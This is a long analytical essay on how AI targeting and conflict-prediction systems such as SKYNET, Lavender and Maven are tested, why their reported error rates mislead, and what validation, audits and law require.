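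Even if the false positive rate really were 0.18%, it would be a problem at full scale. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* notes that the agency had records on 55 million phone users, which implies about 99,000 false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of those users were couriers and the software found 500. Precision would be about 0.5%, so 199 of every 200 people flagged would not be couriers, even though the software did more than 270 times better than chance.

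The agency also ranked all 55 million numbers and counted how many of the top-ranked ones it had already "tasked" (selected for surveillance). A table in *SKYNET* shows one tasked number in the top 100, where random selection would average 0.13, and the agency described this as a sevenfold improvement. Random selection would put at least one tasked number in the top 100 about one time in eight. The top 500 contained five, compared with an expected 0.64, which is very unlikely to be luck. But these matches show only that the software gave high ranks to some people the agency was already interested in.

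Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic". The slides show that the agency hid each courier from the software before testing it, which answers one possible criticism. The criticism that the sample was too small is much harder to answer. A specialist quoted by SC Magazine thought the algorithm itself was good, but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative, and that the validation was inadequate.

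Neither the slides nor the criticism shows that SKYNET killed anyone. SC Magazine doubted the claim of thousands of deaths, and Popular Science noted that the slides might date from 2011 or 2012 and that the agency might since have improved or abandoned the method. The slides are good evidence that the test was weak, but not that a score led directly to a strike.

### Lavender's reported 10% error rate

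In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military was using a system called Lavender to identify people in Gaza as possible targets. The account came from several unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence (Fortune, 2024). According to the report, *'Lavender'*, officers early in the war often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male, even though they knew that the system made what the army regarded as "errors" in about 10% of cases.

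That 10% could be the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly, or the share of all non-militants whom the system flagged. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) cites the Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets. If 10% of them were errors, the system had a precision of 90% and wrongly flagged about 3,700 people. This first reading fits the Guardian's figure much better, because flagging 10% of all non-militants in Gaza, where about two million people live, would have put around 200,000 names on the list.

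The report's account of the test also supports that reading. In that account, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected, and judged that 90% of them were affiliated with Hamas. A sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so the number of errors among 37,000 people could range from about 2,400 to 5,000. The test apparently included nobody the system had left off the list, so it could not measure the capture rate. Any later change to the threshold for flagging people would also have changed the precision.

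The test used affiliation with Hamas as its label, which is not the same as being a lawful target. According to the report, the system sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. The 10% also excludes bystanders. The Washington Times (2024) summarised the report's claim that the army had authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians in pursuit of a senior Hamas official.

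The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times, it described information systems as "merely tools for analysts", who must independently verify that each target complies with international law and the military's own rules. It also told CNN, according to Nover, that it did not use AI to identify terrorists. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says the military claims that the software only manages intelligence and finds correlations in it.

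Records of how long analysts spent on each case and how often they rejected a name would do much to settle the dispute, but the military has not released any. If the military's account is correct, the accuracy of the analysts' final decisions matters more than the accuracy of the software, but it has not published how accurate those decisions were either.

### Project Maven's performance claims

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. The Conversation reports that armed forces have used Maven's targeting software in the Middle East and Ukraine. A newer version, the Maven Smart System, combines several sources of intelligence.

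Officials mostly praise predictive targeting systems for their speed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a claim that advanced AI tools can turn work that once took hours or days "into seconds". The claim is plausible, but a fast system can still be wrong, and speed leaves less time to notice an error.

One public comparison of accuracy comes from Bloomberg, which reported in 2024 that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's figure could fall below 30% in snow. These appear to be capture rates, which mean little without the number of false alarms. The figures are also old, and Maven now works with Claude, a large language model, to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

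The table compares what the public knows about each test.

| System | Task | Sample | Label | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKYNET | Find a hidden courier's phone | 7 couriers and 100,000 random numbers | The agency's own identifications | Leaked agency slides |
| Lavender | Flag members of militant groups | Several hundred flagged people | Judgment of intelligence staff | Unnamed Israeli officers |
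| Maven | Recognise tanks | Not public | Not public | US Army personnel, through Bloomberg |

### Why agreement with analysts is not accuracy

Intelligence staff produced the labels used to test both SKYNET and Lavender, so the scores measure how often the software's output matched the analysts' judgments.

Suppose analysts label 1,000 people as militants or civilians and get 200 of them wrong. Software that matches 950 of the labels appears to be 95% accurate. If all 50 mismatches correct an analyst's mistake, the software classifies 850 people correctly. If they are all new mistakes, it classifies 750 correctly. Its true accuracy is therefore between 75% and 85%, and the test can't show where in that range it falls. A flawless system would match only 800 of the labels, so the test would score it at 80%, below the flawed software.

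The SKYNET slides contain an extreme example. To get more training data, the agency searched its own intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracted the phone numbers, and kept those with travel patterns it called "interesting". A person could appear in such a report because an analyst suspected them, or because they had once called a courier. Software that looks for unusual travel will do well at finding the people in this data because the agency used unusual travel to select them.

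Checking flagged people by hand, as Israeli staff reportedly did, can catch a mistaken identity or an outdated phone number. But if the reviewers use the same intercepted calls and contacts as the software, they are likely to make the same mistakes. If they know the software's output, they may also lean towards agreeing with it.

A better label would come from evidence that neither the software nor its reviewers had used, such as a membership list captured later or a detainee's confirmed history. That evidence exists for only some people, and probably more often for senior militants than for civilians whom the software flagged by mistake. A strike can also destroy this evidence, since a man killed because the software flagged him can no longer show he was harmless. If the military then records him as a militant based on the original intelligence, the error appears in the data as a correct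 prediction.

### How errors come to light after a strike

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. US forces had followed a car for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing an attack for the Islamic State, but he worked for an American aid organisation. The military at first defended the strike and admitted its mistake almost three weeks later, after journalists had traced the driver's movements and interviewed his colleagues. The US Air Force's inspector general reviewed the strike and blamed errors in carrying it out, confirmation bias and poor communication, but did not blame AI.

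The 2026 strike on a school in Iran shows how slowly official findings can emerge. On 28 February, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN mission later counted 157 deaths, and other estimates are as high as 175. The New York Times reported that a preliminary inquiry found the United States at fault. Some of the Defense Intelligence Agency's targeting data was old, and intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against newer imagery.

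In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reported for CNN that the first two stages of the military's damage assessment were complete within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. These stages cover basic questions such as whether a weapon struck and damaged its intended target, which it can do even when that target is a school. Three sources told Cohen that military leaders had held off on ordering the next stage, a standard review of the intelligence.

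According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers said that an officer had submitted an initial investigative report in April and that US Central Command had held it since. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the government had neither released findings nor directly accepted blame. Outsiders assembled much of the public record. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the conflict research group had published the names and ages of the dead.

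The role of AI in the strike on an Iranian school is still uncertain. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. In March, Central Command declined to answer reporters' questions about AI because of the investigation. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the unreleased review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026) relayed those findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that overstates them because the Pentagon had published no conclusion and AI was only one of four causes the officials named.

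Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, but the official inquiry was still unpublished in late October. Even if both statements are right, it is unclear whether the software made an error or passed on an old database entry. An evaluator would need to know which, because new imagery would fix an old entry but might not fix a software error.

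Cases like Kabul and Minab can reveal causes of error, but not how often errors happen. Both became public because the victims included many children and because journalists could obtain video or reach witnesses. A strike that kills one misidentified man in a remote village may never be investigated. To estimate an error rate, a military would have to investigate a random sample of its strikes, including those nobody complained about.

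### Could decision support protect civilians?

The case for these tools is stronger than their critics often allow, because human targeting also has serious faults. The inspector general found that the Kabul video showed a child in the strike area about two minutes before the launch, although a viewer could easily miss it. Software that searches every frame for people might have alerted the crew. RUSI's article also accepts that machine learning could, in theory, help analysts combine many intelligence reports into a much more accurate picture of a potential target.

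The software used before the Minab strike may have included a safeguard. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account of alerts, built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, prompting users to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources said that officials had bypassed the alerts for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. If so, a test of the software alone would have missed the problem, because the alerts worked and commanders overrode them.

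A tool that reduces the error rate can still increase the number of errors. Suppose analysts working by hand approve 100 targets, of which 15% are wrong, and with software they approve 1,000, of which 10% are wrong. The number of wrongly chosen targets rises from 15 to 100 even though the error rate falls. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes the scholars Renic and Schwarz, who argue that with systems like those reported in Gaza, "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome". It is hard to establish whether they are right about the purpose, but errors can increase in this way whether or not anyone intends to expand targeting.

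Supporters who claim that AI reduces civilian harm therefore need a count of the civilians harmed in similar operations with and without the tool, as well as a precision figure. The public accounts of SKYNET, Lavender and Maven contain no such comparison. Militaries may have run one in secret, and they have good reasons to hide details that would help an enemy avoid detection, such as the features that the software looks for. Those reasons apply much less to the number of cases in a test, the source of the labels or the share of flags that turned out to be wrong. Los Angeles researchers and Plainfield reporters published these details about burglary.

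## Building a validation case for a conflict prediction system

A validation case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is fit for one stated use under stated conditions. The people who want to use the system write the case, and a reviewer from outside the operation, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee with security clearance, looks for weak points. The reviewer should take the questions in order, because a failure at an early step makes the later evidence worth little. For example, a high accuracy score means little if the system helped produce the labels it is scored against.

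### The exact use and claim

"The system identifies militants" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that in one named province, over the next six months, at least half of the people on the software's list will be current members of a particular armed group. The claim would also specify that analysts will use the list only to choose whose files to read first. If the unit later wants to use the list to plan raids, it needs a new validation case, because the same errors would do far more harm.

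The police evaluations support this strictness. Very few of Plainfield's forecasts came true, but the robbery and assault forecasts beat chance by much more than the burglary forecasts did, and a single overall judgment of the software would have hidden that difference.

Unlike a crime map, which makes one prediction, a strike depends on a series of decisions. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, by the legal scholar Renato Wolf (2025), separates these decisions into stages. Lawyers decide which class of people the military may attack, and someone picks the features used to identify members of that class. Software and analysts then sort individuals by those features, and someone has to find the person selected. An error at any stage can kill a civilian. In 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because targeting staff had mistaken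 it for another building.

These errors also compound. If 90% of the names on a list are right, and the tracking software finds the right person 90% of the time, about 81% of strikes will reach a member of the group. A claim about the list alone would leave out nearly half of the mistakes.

### An outcome the system did not help to produce

Software can seldom detect the fact that makes someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, so it relies on what Wolf calls proxy features. Media reports about Israel's targeting software mentioned belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. None of these makes anyone a lawful target, and families fleeing a war also change address.

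To measure how closely the proxies match real membership, the evaluator needs a record of members from a source that did not use the proxies, such as a captured membership list. Each label also needs a date, because flagging a man in June is an error if he left the group in March. Lawyers should then check separately how many of the confirmed members were lawful targets, because an armed group may have cooks and clerks whose status is open to dispute.

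Police evaluators can compare crime records with a victim survey. Few people would tell a survey interviewer that they belong to an armed group, so a military evaluator will have fewer labels, and the people labeled will be less representative.

### A silent test in the theatre of use

During a silent test, analysts work as usual and record their own judgments, while the evaluator keeps the software's predictions sealed. Commanders still act on everything they would have known without the software, so nobody has to ignore a threat for the sake of the test. After a fixed period, the evaluator scores the software, the analysts and a simple rule, such as "has phoned two known members", against the independent labels.

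The tests in Kent and Los Angeles are good evidence that this method works and that the simple rule belongs in it, but they can't show that a system tested in one war will work in another. According to a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog (ICRC, 2019), historical data from a changing or poorly understood environment is generally unsuitable for training a model with a tolerable error rate. The test therefore has to take place where the military plans to use the system, and recently enough that the results still apply.

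Small samples are a problem here too. If independent evidence confirms 50 members and the software had flagged 45 of them, its capture rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The true rate may be even lower, because the members an army can confirm are often those who were easiest to find.

Developers may offer synthetic data to fill the gap. Testers can use it to check whether the software fails when a sensor breaks or a file is incomplete, but they can't use it to measure how often real civilians behave like members of an armed group, because whoever generated the data had to choose that rate in advance.

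Outside events are also more likely to interfere with a silent test in war than in Kent, because analysts' ordinary work still leads to raids and strikes during the test. The people killed can no longer provide evidence of whether the software was right about them. Nor can the test show how the armed group would react to the software, since the group has had no reason to react yet.

### Error rates for civilians

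In a hypothetical province of 1,000,000 adults, 1,000 belong to an armed group and the rest are civilians. The software flags 90% of the group's members (its capture rate) and 1% of the civilians (its false positive rate).

| | Members | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is about 8%, so the list contains about 11 civilians for every member. For nine out of ten flags to be correct at the same capture rate, the software could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 10,000.

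Wolf argues that measuring the rate of false positives is itself a precaution, because nobody can judge the value of any other safeguard without it. He is right, but he uses "false positive rate" for two different quantities. He defines it as the share of civilians whom the system wrongly flags, but in his example one in 100 flags is wrong. In the invented province, 1% of civilians are wrongly flagged and 92% of flags are wrong. The validation case should give the counts, because a commander who hears "a 1% false positive rate" could easily believe that 99 of every 100 names are correct.

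The list has some value, because a flagged adult is about 80 times as likely to be a member as a random adult (8% versus 0.1%). But the 8% applies to one province. In a neighbouring province with only 100 members among a million adults, precision would fall below 1%.

Even very accurate human review would leave more than half of the approved names on this list wrong. If analysts rejected 90% of the wrong flags and kept 95% of the correct ones, they would approve 855 members and 999 civilians. Spending an hour on each flag would take one analyst over five years of full-time work. At the 20 seconds per person reported from Gaza, the review would take about 60 hours.

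Review helps most when the analyst has information that the software did not use. If all members are men and half of the wrongly flagged civilians are women, checking each person's sex removes 4,995 errors and raises precision to about 15%. Rereading the same phone records might remove hardly any. Wolf describes that kind of check as asking "Does this look right?" and expects its value to depend on the reviewer's time, training and ability to understand the system.

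The evaluator also has to break down the errors by group. Suppose that 100,000 of the adults have fled their homes and that the software treats frequent changes of address as suspicious. It might wrongly flag 5% of them and only 0.55% of everyone else. The overall rate would still be 1%, but displaced people would be nine times as likely as others to be listed by mistake, and they would account for half of the errors despite being a tenth of the adults. Chicago's list and the Oakland study are good reasons to look for such patterns, but they don't show which group will be wrongly flagged most often in a particular war, since that depends on the software's features and data.

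### What an audit can prove

A military without a silent test may instead offer an audit, in which staff check a sample of flagged people by hand. Small audits are weaker evidence than they seem. The table gives the true error rates compatible with each audit result at the 95% confidence level.

| People checked | Errors found | True error rate could be |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | up to 14% |
| 300 | 0 | up to 1% |
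| 300 | 30 | 7% to 14% |
| 3,000 | 0 | up to 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 9% to 11% |

If the true error rate is 1%, an audit of 300 people will find no errors about one time in 20. An error rate of up to 1% would be excellent for a list of people whose files deserve a second look, but on a list of 10,000 people to attack, it could mean 100 dead civilians. A sample of 300 may also contain only 20 members of a small minority, and finding no errors among them would be weak evidence of how the system treats that minority.

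These ranges account only for sampling error. Unresolved cases may matter more. If the checkers classify 240 of the 300 people, find 30 errors and cannot classify the other 60, the error rate in the sample lies between 10%, if all 60 are members, and 30%, if all 60 are civilians. Dropping the unresolved cases would give an error rate of 12.5% and hide this uncertainty.

Auditing flagged people also can't identify the members the software missed. In the invented province, only one in about 9,900 unflagged adults is a member, so an evaluator would have to investigate that many people, on average, to find one missed member. The only practical way to estimate the capture rate is to use confirmed members from an independent source. The evaluator should still mix some unflagged people into the audit so that the checkers can't assume every file belongs to a suspect.

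To check a predictive policing system, interviewers can look for unreported crime by knocking on doors in randomly chosen grid squares. In a conflict, visiting a suspected fighter's neighbours might get people killed, so a military audit will often depend on documents, which are likely to contain the same mistakes as the data the software used.

### The effect of acting on predictions

Even an accurate list may not reduce violence. The police trials tested this by randomising maps, patrols or districts. An officer sent to the wrong street in such a trial can leave.

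Nobody may run the same experiment with lethal force. An attack is lawful only if its target is lawful, and random selection can't establish that. If researchers drew names at random from the list in the invented province, most of the people killed would be civilians who had never agreed to take part. If independent evidence had instead already shown that everyone in the draw was a lawful target, sparing half of them might well be legal, because the law of armed conflict permits attacks on fighters but doesn't require them. But that trial would leave people exposed to attacks by the spared fighters, and it would measure the effect of killing fighters rather than the value of the software.

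Weaker evidence is still available:

- **Archived cases.** Analysts judge old cases whose true answers are known, and a random half of the cases come with the software's output. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5% would take about 430 cases in each half. Analysts in an exercise are under less pressure than in an operation, and cases with known answers may be unusually easy.
- **Non-violent uses.** A military can randomise which villages get an extra warning or which convoys get the software's suggested route, provided that nobody loses protection they would otherwise have had.
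- **Software that can only object.** Units adopt the software in an order drawn by lot, and it may only query targets that people have already approved. A mistake then delays a strike on a real fighter, which can also cost lives, but it doesn't add a civilian to the list.
- **Comparisons over time.** An evaluator compares civilian harm before and after a unit adopts the software with the trend in similar units. This is the weakest design, because armies usually adopt new tools when the fighting is also changing.

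None of these would show that acting on the software's flags reduces attacks. The police trials cannot show this either, because their results for patrols are mostly too uncertain to apply confidently even to another city.

### Spillover and deliberate deception

The hot spots studies justify testing for displacement instead of assuming it, and the Bogotá trial shows how large a study must be to detect it. A military evaluator has to count attacks across the whole area the armed group can reach, as well as the civilians killed, injured or detained there.

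Burglars adapt to patrols but rarely try to corrupt a police database. An armed group can corrupt a prediction system's data without touching its software, for example by giving its members' old phones to civilians, which lowers the system's precision. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how the department tests AI-enabled systems for operational use, calls for tests against this kind of data poisoning and attempts to evade detection.

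Civilians adapt as well. If people learn that the army detains those who have phoned the wrong person, they may change their numbers out of fear. If the system treats changing phones as suspicious, acting on its list would then lead to more false flags.

### Monitoring and the power to stop

A military list can generate its own supporting evidence, just as patrols in the urn model produced the records that justified more patrols. Analysts watch the people on the list, find more contacts among them and feed those contacts back into the software. The records should show which information was collected only because the software had flagged someone, and the evaluator should exclude that information from retraining and scoring.

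Conditions can also change without any feedback. The table returns to the invented province.

| | Members flagged | Civilians flagged | Total flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8.3% |
| Civilians flee, and the false positive rate doubles | 900 | 19,980 | 20,880 | 4.3% |
| Half the members leave the group | 450 | 9,995 | 10,445 | 4.3% |

Precision falls by half in both cases. The first change would be obvious within days, because the list nearly doubles in length. When half the members leave, the list hardly shortens, so only fresh labels would show the drop in precision. Automatic alarms for unusual data are useful, but they can't replace regular audits.

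Someone must then have the authority to act on a bad result. Chicago retired its list in 2019, three years after a published evaluation found no sign that the list protected the people on it. A military commander during a campaign will have stronger reasons than a police chief to keep a fast system running. The validation case should name an official outside that commander's chain of command who can suspend the system, and set the conditions for suspension in advance. These might include an audit in which the upper limit of the estimated error rate exceeds the agreed rate, a new data source, or a large movement of people.

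Approval should also expire after a fixed period, so that the system's users have to show that it still works, rather than someone else having to prove that it has failed. The Department of Defense manual provides for automatic alerts and for disengaging a fielded system or returning it to an earlier version. These controls need safeguards against impatient users, since officials reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence before the Minab school strike.

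The software's supplier may not be able to set limits either. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon has moved towards a policy that requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models.

### Grading uses by the harm of an error

No single level of accuracy is good enough for every purpose. The table suggests a minimum for five uses.

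| Use | Cost of a wrong prediction | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warning civilians or aid workers | Needless flight, and less trust in the next warning | A local silent test in which the system beats a simple forecast from past attacks |
| Routing convoys or patrols | Delay, or a more dangerous road | The same test, a field trial, and a count of attacks elsewhere |
| Choosing whom to watch | Loss of privacy, and lasting suspicion | Precision measured with independent labels, error rates by group, and a ban on further uses |
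| Detention | Loss of liberty, and possible abuse | The evidence needed for surveillance, plus separate evidence about the person and a chance to contest it |
| Force | Death, including of bystanders | Separate evidence strong enough to justify the attack without the prediction |

The policing research helps most with the first two uses, which involve places. A warning that is right one time in 12, as flags are in the invented province, might be well worth having if people only have to stay indoors for an evening.

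At the same precision, detaining everyone on the list would mean locking up 9,990 civilians to hold 900 members. The Fourth Geneva Convention allows an occupying power to intern civilians only for imperative reasons of security, and an 8% chance of membership is a very poor reason. McGregor writes on the Red Cross blog that predictive algorithms also increasingly face challenges under human rights law. ICRC's *Outsourcing humanity* (2025) argues that guards need regular contact with detainees and that humans must remain involved between a system's inputs and the resulting decisions.

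Some uses of force probably can't be validated adequately. The clearest example is attacking people because their phone use, contacts or movements resemble those of known fighters. To support a false positive rate of one in 10,000, an evaluator would need to test the system on about 30,000 confirmed civilians without wrongly flagging any. The evaluator would also need independent labels for members of the armed group who are trying to hide, and the result would start to go out of date as soon as the group changed its habits. A reviewer should not accept a score based on such resemblance as evidence that someone is a lawful target.

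It could still serve as a lead. But to raise a flagged person's chance of membership from 8% to 95%, an analyst would need further evidence about 210 times as likely to turn up for a member as for a wrongly flagged civilian. Clear footage of the person firing a rocket might be that strong, but a second phone contact rarely will be.

Software that recognises tanks is easier to validate. A tank is a military object in almost any setting, and evaluators can collect thousands of images whose contents they know. They can then measure how often the software mistakes a lorry for a tank in snow, at night or from a poor angle. They would still have to test the people who use the software, but they can check whether it identified a tank correctly without relying on an analyst's suspicion.

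### What the law requires

The main legal duty to check a target comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not civilian. They must also take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians nearby, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires that they be considered one.

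As Wolf reads it, a precaution is "feasible" when the benefit to civilians outweighs the military drawbacks, such as delay or missed targets. That benefit depends on the starting error rate. A check that halves the errors spares 100 people if 200 of 1,000 approved names are wrong, but only five if ten are wrong, and a commander could then more easily argue that the delay isn't worth it. Nobody can make this comparison properly without measuring the error rate. Wolf also thinks that using a system with an extremely high rate of uncorrected errors could amount to an indiscriminate attack, which is illegal whatever the military benefit.

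The law sets no percentage for how certain an attacker must be about a target. Rules of engagement often require "positive identification", which ICRC's *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) explains as reasonable certainty that the target is legitimate. Lawyers may disagree about whether that means 90% or 99%, but 8% is clearly too low.

Article 36 of the same Protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The legal magazine *JUSTICE* notes that neither the United States nor Israel has joined the Protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons anyway. The duty to verify targets applies to more states, because it is probably also customary law, which binds states that haven't joined the Protocol.

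It is less clear whether a program that only recommends targets needs a weapons review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish research institute, recommends that states consider a separate international process for AI decision support systems and draw on lessons from debates about autonomous weapons. If an officer approves nearly every recommendation, it matters little to a person on the target list that the program only recommends.

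### What US testing policy adds

US policy already includes many of the procedures the police forces lacked. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers withhold a set of test cases from developers and include conditions missing from the training data. They report precision and recall as well as overall accuracy, and they test the software together with its operators, including whether the operators notice when it fails. Programme managers must plan what will trigger new tests after the system enters service.

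The manual has gaps, though. It lets each programme set its own required scores, so a system with low precision could pass. Its description of system safety mentions harm to users, equipment and other systems, but not to civilians. As issued in December 2024, it also excludes generative AI, because the department considered its test procedures for it immature. The Maven system now works with a large language model, a form of generative AI.

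Good scores on the required measures may not be enough either. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures may not correspond directly to operational performance. For example, the algorithm in the Los Angeles trial captured more crime than the analysts did, but it did not reduce crime detectably more than they did.

A separate policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, so software that only shows names to an analyst may fall outside it. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the memorandum also gave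 the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to produce standard testing methods, which they will publish only "where appropriate".

The memorandum could make testing more consistent, but its main aim is speed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as directing agencies to adopt AI faster and revoking some earlier restrictions. A week after Trump signed it, the US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risk of a rushed update and asked how the department would limit the dangers of any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

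*USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that allows wider use of AI in designating targets. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). In the invented province, even careful reviewers would approve more civilians than members as targets, which supports the witnesses' concern.

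### Three objections

Commanders have to act under uncertainty, and waiting can also lead to deaths. If a useful system spends six months in a silent test, some attacks that it might have prevented will happen. The law allows for this by requiring only feasible checks. But a commander can't know how much, if at all, a score with an unknown error rate reduces his uncertainty. If the list might be 8% correct or 90% correct, he can't tell whether a name on it calls for a closer look or an immediate raid. The risk of waiting is a good reason to approve warnings and convoy routing early, on modest evidence, while the tests for more dangerous uses continue. In a sudden emergency, soldiers can still respond to what they see, such as a man aiming a weapon at them.

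Human analysts also make mistakes, so it would be unfair to demand perfection only from software. Wolf points out that these systems are not inherently less accurate than people. A validation should test both on the same cases and audit approved targets whether or not software suggested them. Even if the error rates are equal, the errors may be distributed differently. An analyst who wrongly treats frequent changes of address as suspicious affects only the files they review, and a colleague may disagree, while software that has learned the same rule applies it to a million people at once. The comparison should also include the number of targets approved.

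The hardest objection to answer fully is that secrecy rules out an outside review. A military has good reason to hide both the features its software looks for and the capture rate, since an enemy could use the knowledge that half of its couriers go unnoticed. *The Case for AI-Based Decision Support Systems Oversight* (Liu, 2024) nevertheless calls for much greater transparency about these systems. Reviewers with security clearance could examine the full case, including the failed tests, and draw their own audit sample. The public could still see the size of the test, who labelled the cases, how many cases remained unresolved and what share of the flags were wrong. Cleared reviewers may still be too close to the agency they review, and outsiders would have to take the underlying labels on trust. If a military won't show its error rates even to a cleared reviewer, that reviewer should treat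 the system as untested.
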